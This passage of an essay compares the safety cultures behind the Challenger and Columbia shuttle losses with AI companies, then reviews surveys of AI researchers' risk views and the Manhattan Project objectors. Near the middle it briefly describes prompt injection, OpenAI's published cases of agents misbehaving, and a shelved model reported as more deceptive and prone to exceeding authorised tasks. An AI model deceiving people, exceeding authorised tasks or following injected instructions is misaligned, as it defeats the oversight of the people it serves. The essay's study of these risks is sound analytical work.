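| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed main rings and heat had reached a backup | Called the condition "not desirable but" acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring at the nozzle had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Placed a restriction on later launches, then waived it six times in a row |

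By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 the damage at the nozzle reached 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed the main ring would seal, and this one never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told him that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, NASA should have suspected it was wrong for the others.

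One safety check made the damage more common. Engineers blew air between the rings to test for leaks, and the air made holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As they raised the pressure at the nozzle from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but accepted them, because a weaker test could miss a ring that did not seal.

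In 1982 NASA changed the joint's official rating from "Criticality 1R", which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, to the stricter "Criticality 1", which meant that it had no backup. Many managers still believed that the backup would work in all but rare cases, and some documents kept the old rating. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, gives the two ratings in the opposite order and describes the change as a demotion. The actual order is more worrying because it shows that an organisation can formally acknowledge a danger and carry on as before.

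In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if they did not assign a team to the joints. Thiokol formed one, but that October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. On 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system recorded the ring problems as closed at Thiokol's request, though nobody had fixed them. When the commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that the entry was a mistake and that the problem was still open.

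### The night before the launch

*Challenger* was due to take off on 28 January 1986 in near-freezing weather. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and in a Thiokol test at 50°F, a ring had still not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida and recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

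George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had been objecting to a new temperature rule introduced on the eve of a launch. Some evidence supported him, since soot had passed a ring in a launch at 75°F and rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F.

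When the NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend a launch.

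Lund later explained that he was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This change in the burden of proof can decide the outcome without any new evidence. Suppose the data indicate a 20% chance that a joint will fail. The launch stops if engineers must show that the chance is below 1%, but goes ahead if they must show that failure is more likely than not. People who accept the second rule tolerate far more risk, even if they never discuss how much is acceptable.

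Better use of the data would have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had compared them with the flights without damage. The commission found that heat had affected rings between the booster segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 200.

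The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument. Late that night Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the matter belonged to his own level of management, which had resolved it. The next morning *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

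### Mistake or misconduct

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought it was a typical case of misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She told the magazine that when she read the original records, she "found something completely different".

Vaughan rejected what she calls, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the "amoral calculator" model, which holds that managers break rules when they expect to gain more than they would lose. She proposed instead that NASA and Thiokol had undergone a normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known departure from its safety standard as acceptable because earlier departures did no visible harm. Each decision to fly with damaged O-rings became a precedent for the next. The people involved could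 follow every procedure and believe they were being careful.

Much of the testimony fits this. Engineers had analysed the damage before managers accepted it, and formal reviews had approved the flights. Even Boisjoly told the commission he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested the backup would seal during the first fraction of a second. Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol, which would be odd for someone ready to break any rule to launch. A manager who expected the shuttle to explode would also have had nothing to gain by launching it.

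However, Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book goes too far when it says she found that no rules were broken. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch restrictions to the next level of management, but Marshall did not report this one. The commission also concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan's theory explains the years of flying with damage better than it explains the night before the launch, when the engineers were no longer treating the risk as normal. Their managers overruled them under pressure, though probably without expecting anyone to die.

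### What happened again

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Sixteen days later hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come off and hit it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had broken away from the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Engineers had come to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance problem. Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, a large piece damaged a booster. NASA gave the problem a lower classification than usual and postponed the deadline for correcting it.

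While *Columbia* was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", but the engineers could hardly show how serious the damage was without the images. As in 1986, NASA was asking its engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Before *Challenger*, engineers had written many increasingly anxious memos, but the board found nothing similar about the foam. Normalization seems to have gone further with the foam, since most of the people who might have raised an alarm no longer saw a reason to.

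The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it looks, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The facts about the foam and the requests for images still support her, because NASA repeated the pattern seventeen years later with a different part and mostly different people.

### Success as evidence

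Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Like Apollo's safe returns, that record was compatible with a high risk. The chance of 24 safe flights was 48% if the risk on each flight was 3%, and 98% if it was 0.1%. Someone who had thought these two risks equally likely at the start should still have given the higher one a probability of about a third after those flights.

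Flights that returned with damaged rings should have counted even less as successes. Each showed that the joint did not work as designed, and each avoided something worse only because the burn was short enough or the damage shallow enough. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. People were more willing to take the risk if they knew that earlier rovers had escaped harm by luck. The participants had no historic mission or real deadline, so the tendency does not depend on either.

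### Nobody holds the whole picture

Large organisations have to summarise, because nobody at the top could take in everything that people below them know. Vaughan calls the resulting loss of information structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed low temperature as a concern. By the time the analysis reached NASA headquarters, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

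A concern that has to go through four managers, each with a 70% chance of passing it on, has only a 24% chance of reaching the top. A manager who believes their team has settled the matter will see no reason to raise it with anyone else, as Mulloy's call to Aldrich shows. Division of labour also weakens the position of people who raise concerns. Thiokol's engineers knew about cold rubber but not what other evidence Marshall might have, so they could easily assume somebody else had a better reason for confidence.

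### Doubting the messenger

When Congress investigated the Apollo fire, Baron said that a colleague knew exactly what had caused it. The colleague denied this and testified that Baron got his information from anonymous phone calls, according to an introduction to Baron in *An Apollo Report*. Baron and his family died a week later when a train hit their car. His critics had good reason to doubt some of his claims. Yet investigators confirmed that North American's work had been poor, so a warning can be worth following up even when the person giving it is unreliable.

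Boisjoly and Thompson were much harder to dismiss, because they were specialists describing damage that Boisjoly had seen himself. But they worked for a contractor. Astronomy recounts a psychological explanation popular before Vaughan's, groupthink, in which NASA staff were inclined to stereotype them as outsiders. After Boisjoly testified, some of his colleagues shunned him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that he had opposed the launch, and the company then moved him to a lesser job. It restored him only after members of Congress protested.

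In the *Columbia* case, engineers at NASA's Langley centre said afterwards that they had kept quiet partly because people "need to stick to their expertise". But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles was highly influential even though he lacked the expertise to judge the part of the wing that the foam had hit. His influence seems to have come more from his position in the organisation than from what he knew.

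### What a heroic story adds

Deadlines and budgets explain much of this. NASA wanted up to 24 shuttle flights a year, and Thiokol wanted to keep its contract. Such pressure makes people want to launch, but it does not by itself make them believe the launch will be safe. Memories of Apollo may have contributed to that belief. The board blamed a "Can-Do" attitude left over from the Apollo years for making staff reluctant to say that something could not be done and managers unwilling to listen to outside experts.

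A heroic frontier narrative can also make a failure seem like a step towards success. When investigators criticised NASA for the Apollo fire, its administrator, James Webb, replied that they had found error but also "the capability to overcome error", according to Time. Such confidence can make every fault look fixable, as can AI developers' belief that they control the risk.

Yet the shuttle managers were not behaving much like explorers. The board criticised them for treating an experimental vehicle as an ordinary working one with a regular schedule. *Challenger* carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, partly to show that spaceflight was open to civilians. People who thought they were in unknown territory might have been more alarmed when a part behaved unexpectedly. Hospital staff who skip safety checks under pressure can also come to see this as normal, so warnings can lose their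 force without a frontier story. At NASA, the story probably contributed confidence inherited from past triumphs.

### Warnings at AI companies

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superintelligence. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He was complaining about priorities, and his own team had lost out on resources. His complaint shows that commercial work was competing with safety research, but not that OpenAI had come to accept failures it once considered dangerous. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes more recent worries among researchers about the same imbalance across the industry.

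The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI more directly in a 2025 essay. He was mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will follow them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison discussed the essay and asked whether anyone would care about such weaknesses before one caused harm that made headlines. Companies that connect vulnerable systems to private data and see nothing go wrong may mistake the lack of serious attacks so far for evidence that the practice is safe.

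Rehberger argues by analogy, and nobody has yet studied an AI company's internal records as Vaughan studied NASA's. Such a study would also have more trouble identifying departures from a standard. The booster's design specified that hot gas should not erode the rings, so anyone could recognise the first damage as a departure, but AI developers often have no equally clear specification of what a model must never do. The best evidence of normalization would be a company that wrote down a limit, found that a model exceeded it, released the model anyway, and then raised the limit to match.

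By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. People at NASA became less alarmed in the same situation, as incidents accumulated without ending in disaster. But publishing the cases lets outsiders look for trends, which NASA had no systematic way of doing even after *Challenger*. To do this well, outsiders would also need to know how many times agents ran without trouble and under what conditions. The temperature data that NASA's managers considered in 1986 left out the equivalent information about flights without problems.

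NASA's top officials did not know that engineers opposed the *Challenger* launch, whereas the heads of AI companies hear general warnings about catastrophe and often repeat them in public. Structural secrecy therefore cannot explain why they keep developing AI despite those warnings, but it could still keep them from hearing about a particular test result, especially if a company restricts information to protect its secrets.

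OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that poor test results can still stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. With a release date set and strong competitors, OpenAI had commercial reasons to treat the results as acceptable, but it applied its standard. The decision was easier because OpenAI was able to release a successor in November. A harder test would be a model that failed while a rival was pulling ahead and no replacement was nearly ready.

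## What surveys of AI researchers show

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows only what a few executives were willing to risk. Surveys have reached many of the thousands of other people who work on AI, though mostly at universities. If a heroic frontier narrative changes how researchers judge danger, the effect should be strongest among those closest to the mission, and surveys are one way to check this.

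### Optimism and inevitability

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 of the responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government, so the averages mostly reflect academic opinion.

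The researchers were much more positive about AI than the public. Some 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the UK public. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw them as roughly equal. Researchers and the public disagreed much less about harms. When choosing from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers therefore differed from the public mainly in how much good they expected. A hopeful story about AI could explain this, but so could using AI every day and finding it helpful.

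About 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although Tech Brew reports that only 29% of all respondents wanted this and about 40% opposed it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). The "someone worse" argument would lead people to want fast development while fearing AGI, but the respondents who wanted speed may not have been the ones who named these risks. Both differences could also arise because people who think AGI will never arrive have little reason to hurry towards it or fear it.

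The wording is also ambiguous. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and respondents who called it inevitable may have meant that they expected people to choose to build it, not that nobody could prevent it.

Two thirds of the researchers thought that the makers of an AI system should be accountable for its effects. Since 51% called AGI inevitable, at least one in six held both views, so researchers who believe a technology is inevitable do not always excuse the people who build it. However, nearly a quarter of the answers to an open question about worries concerned what users might do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier summary of the same survey, reports that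 researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". This resembles Amodei's position that society must have a say in how people use AI.

Researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their chief worry (7%, compared with 4%), which is surprising if many of them are strong believers in AI's promise. But these respondents worked at all kinds of firms, and probably few were building frontier models.

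### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Only 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A team member wrote about the survey in Karanam, in an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Its headline includes the answer that the survey "suggests not".

That claim goes too far, because the question let respondents name only one worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still name misinformation, which is already happening. The team also put answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment in separate categories. Adding these to the answers about existential risk brings the total to as much as 12%.

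*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The response rate was 15%. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Good long-run outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

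Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build AI that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the team had left out conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that the group behind the survey had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk.

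The survey's lead author, Katja Grace, answered many of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so unconcerned people did not quit in large numbers at the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

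This is strong evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about wording, since someone who has barely considered a question may pick a small round number. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

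The table shows how much the answer depends on the question and on who is asked. The most recent figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The figures for computational linguists and for Karger's study come from Grace and colleagues' review of other surveys.

| Who answered | What they estimated or chose | Result |
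|---|---|---|
| 4,260 authors of AI papers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| 2,778 authors of AI papers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
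| AI experts in Karger's study, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) in Karger's study, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | Median 62% |

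The 62% and the 0.38% do not contradict each other, because an accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than extinction. The 25% comes from people who mostly chose their careers because they thought the danger was high, so treating it as typical of AI researchers would be misleading. Presenting the 3% from UCL as an estimate of the danger would be just as misleading.

### If nobody had to fall behind

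Grace and colleagues also asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a company that slowed down would not lose ground to a careless rival. Even so, only 35% preferred slower progress, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% wanted faster progress.

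In the same survey, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 23% of researchers saw that much danger and still did not want progress to slow down. Fear of rivals cannot explain this. They may have thought the benefits justified the risk, as in some of Charles Jones's calculations, or doubted that slower progress would make AI safer. They were also judging the pace of 2023, and some might choose differently now.

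### Seeing danger and benefit together

Like Amodei, many AI scientists evidently expect great good from AI without concluding that it is safe, although the affect heuristic would lead people who like AI to think it safe. In a 2025 study, Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive.

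Two other surveys published in 2025 also suggest that experts' enthusiasm has limits. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But both groups wanted more regulation, which a simple account based on self-interest would not predict.

In an AAAI survey of 475 members, about 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The question about priorities asked respondents to choose between a mission and caution more directly than most surveys do, but almost anyone would endorse an "acceptable" balance. The AAAI would have learned more about its members' risk tolerance by asking what balance they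 would accept.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind these disagreements. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. They also tended to think that others overstated the catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they favoured more caution.

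The "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

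There is only weak evidence that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments about AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even this correlation may partly reflect that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field then tried to change respondents' minds by having each of them read one of four short passages, three of which warned about dangerous technology, but their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading may be too little to persuade someone, but the result gives no support to the idea that hearing the arguments would change sceptics' minds.

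The survey is also small. Its response rate was about 10%, and the published percentages suggest that it included only about eight safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and 14 people from industry. Of the experts, 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract misreports this as the share who "had heard of" it. At least 37% had heard of it, since 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it and knew nothing more.

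Industry respondents were the least likely to agree that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, they averaged 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. They were also the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. These views are compatible, since someone who builds products may value safety work because it makes the products reliable. But there were only 14 industry respondents, so either result could easily be due to chance.

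### Researchers at frontier companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left them. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating it, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

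The company researchers said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and one was impressed that leaders themselves raised worries about it and encouraged staff to think about them. One PhD student said that bringing up an intelligence explosion in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". From these interviews, frontier companies do not seem to keep their mission attractive by discouraging talk of danger. But a company can discuss catastrophe freely and still underrate a worrying test result, and the interviews did not cover how companies handle such results.

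Participants explained the difference between companies and universities in several ways. A former company researcher thought that people at companies had seen progress first-hand and remembered earlier arguments against it that "just turned out to be false". Company researchers said that "deep believers" often left academia to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what AI can do.

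All of these could be true at once, and 25 interviews cannot show which matters most. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The participants may therefore take extreme scenarios more seriously than most researchers do.

The July 2026 statement on slowing AI shows the minimum number of frontier employees who were willing to support such a request publicly. It does not show what other employees thought, since they may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it. An anonymous poll would help, and even the Manhattan Project polled some of its Chicago scientists in July 1945. Grace ran her survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts said the results were coming soon. That survey could show whether opinion had changed, but because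 it recruits people who have published papers, it will miss many employees of companies that publish little.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who designed and relied on guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He proposed that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it but do not produce the knowledge behind it. The engineers who tested the guidance systems were fairly uncertain because they knew how much judgement went into a claim about accuracy. Opponents of the missile programme, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were uncertain because they distrusted it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed group forms a dip between the other two, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

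Space shuttle managers relied on the engineers' work but were far more confident in the shuttle than the engineers were. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, executives, investors and sales staff will be more confident that AI is controllable than the people who test the models.

O'Donovan and colleagues write that their results support an idea similar to the certainty trough, that "distance lends enchantment" and the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their survey does not really show this, because it found that researchers disagree with each other, which could happen even if each of them was certain. The team also had no comparable answers from executives or investors, who should be the least uncertain according to the certainty trough.

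The interviews seem to contradict MacKenzie's idea, because company researchers, who were closest to the most capable models, were more confident than academics that AI would automate research. A defender could answer that academics are outsiders here and so belong on the far side of the trough. But the idea predicts very little if its defenders can place each group after seeing the results. Company researchers may also be surer than academics only that powerful AI is coming, and not that it will be safe.

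In a 2005 study of climate modellers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some were so invested in their models that other scientists were better at seeing the weaknesses. Detailed knowledge gives an AI researcher more reasons for doubt, but years of work on a model could make those doubts harder to accept.

### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

In fields without a grand mission, scientists' views of risk also vary with their employers. In a 1992 study of American toxicologists, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found that those in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than their colleagues in universities and government did. In 1986 Frances Lynn had reported that among specialists in workplace health, those employed by industry were more likely than those in government to think that cancer-causing substances have a safe dose. The industry specialists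 were also more politically conservative, so some of the difference may have come from values they held before they took the job.

In a study published in 1993, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Even after allowing for discipline, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations, for private laboratories or as business consultants.

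The gap between company and university AI researchers need not be explained by heroic narratives, since few people see managing nuclear waste as heroic. Barke and Jenkins-Smith also asked how willing scientists were to impose risks on people who had not consented, which the large AI surveys did not ask. Life scientists were more strongly opposed than physical scientists and engineers. That question measures risk tolerance, whereas asking for the chance of extinction measures only how dangerous people think AI is.

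### Story, self-interest or honest disagreement

When company researchers say that the public worries too much, they may have concluded from the evidence that AI is safer than people think, or they may be protecting their salaries and shares, or repeating a story in which they are humanity's pioneers. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, because all three would lead to the same answer. People who already hold such views may also be more likely to take jobs at AI companies, in which case working there did not cause the views.

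There is good independent evidence that researchers honestly disagree about the danger. Field found that people's views about it correlated with their views on technical questions, such as whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself. People who have studied the subject for years also disagree widely. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero.

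Such differences can persist after long discussion. In a study published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI debated 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with strong records. The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Forecasters can think that AI is safe without owning shares in an AI company or believing that they are on a historic mission.

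Honest disagreement about the danger can explain why someone who sees almost no risk would build AI, but not why someone as worried as Hubinger continues to work at Anthropic. People like him can honestly disagree with critics only about whether leaving would help or how much risk the benefits justify. These are the judgements a heroic story could influence most, and surveys have paid much less attention to them than to the chance of catastrophe.

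Self-interest would be easier to test. If it explained why company and university researchers differ, employees with more valuable shares should be less worried, and people who left and sold their shares should become more worried on average. But people who left because they were already worried would produce the same pattern, so surveys would need to cover the same people before and after they left.

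### How to measure belief in a mission

None of these surveys measured whether respondents believed they were on a historic mission. Thinking that AGI is inevitable or that AI will do great good is only part of a heroic frontier narrative, which also requires exceptional people who act on humanity's behalf. A better survey would measure belief in this narrative separately from how dangerous respondents think AI is, how much risk they tolerate and how much they discount warnings.

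| What to measure | What to ask AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Belief in the story | How far do you agree that your team's work is a turning point in history, and that your colleagues are unusually fit to do it for humanity? |
| Estimate of danger | What is the chance that your company's next model causes a catastrophe, given the precautions you expect it to take? |
| Risk tolerance | How high would that chance have to be before you would want the company to stop? |
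| Attachment to being first | If a rival with equally good precautions could finish sooner, would you want your company to help it? |
| Discounting of warnings | How worrying is this test result? (Half see their own company's name on it, and half see a rival's.) |
| Self-interest | How much of your wealth depends on the company's success? |

The question about warnings would work as an experiment. If researchers found the same result less worrying when it was attributed to their own company, and this difference was larger among strong believers in the mission, the story would probably be contributing to it. The description would have to give both companies the same precautions, because researchers might have good reasons to trust their own company's. The analysis would also need to compare believers and non-believers with similar shareholdings, to separate the story's influence from that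 of money.

Such a survey would need many more people than Field could recruit. To reliably detect a difference between 50% of one group and 60% of another, researchers need about 390 people in each. Frontier companies have enough staff, but employees would answer honestly only if they trusted that managers would never see their individual answers. An outside organisation would have to run the survey, ideally questioning people when they join and again a few years later. It could then see whether the companies attract people who already accept more risk or people come to accept more after they arrive.

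## Researchers who object, leave or stay

Researchers' actions are better evidence than their survey answers of how much their doubts matter to them. Answering a survey carries no risk, but objecting openly can lose a researcher a promotion, and leaving means giving up the job. Many scientists on the atomic bomb project objected to how the government planned to use the weapon, but apparently only one left for moral reasons.

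### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner that March at which General Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany.

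Rotblat still stayed for another nine months. He asked to leave at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, because the threat of a German bomb had been his only reason for accepting the work. A writer for The New York Review of Books who had corresponded with him reported that he left because of the Alsos Mission's findings.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved the story, but he had broken a security rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe. Officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His departure could hardly persuade his colleagues to leave too, because they did not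 know the real reason.

Rotblat talked with other scientists about why they stayed, both before he announced his decision to leave and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take up the question once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat did, but feared that saying so would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

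The test took place only three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so the scientists who wanted to wait for it left themselves very little time. Those who wanted to wait for peace could influence only later bombs.

Rotblat's list of reasons for staying does not include the work's historic importance, which counts against the heroic explanation. But someone drawn by that importance might have called it curiosity, and Rotblat was recalling, forty years later, people who had stayed when he left. He did not claim to be morally superior to them, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar war came.

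### Objections from Chicago

By 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work on the bomb, and its scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about the consequences. On 11 June seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of humanity and therefore had a duty to speak.

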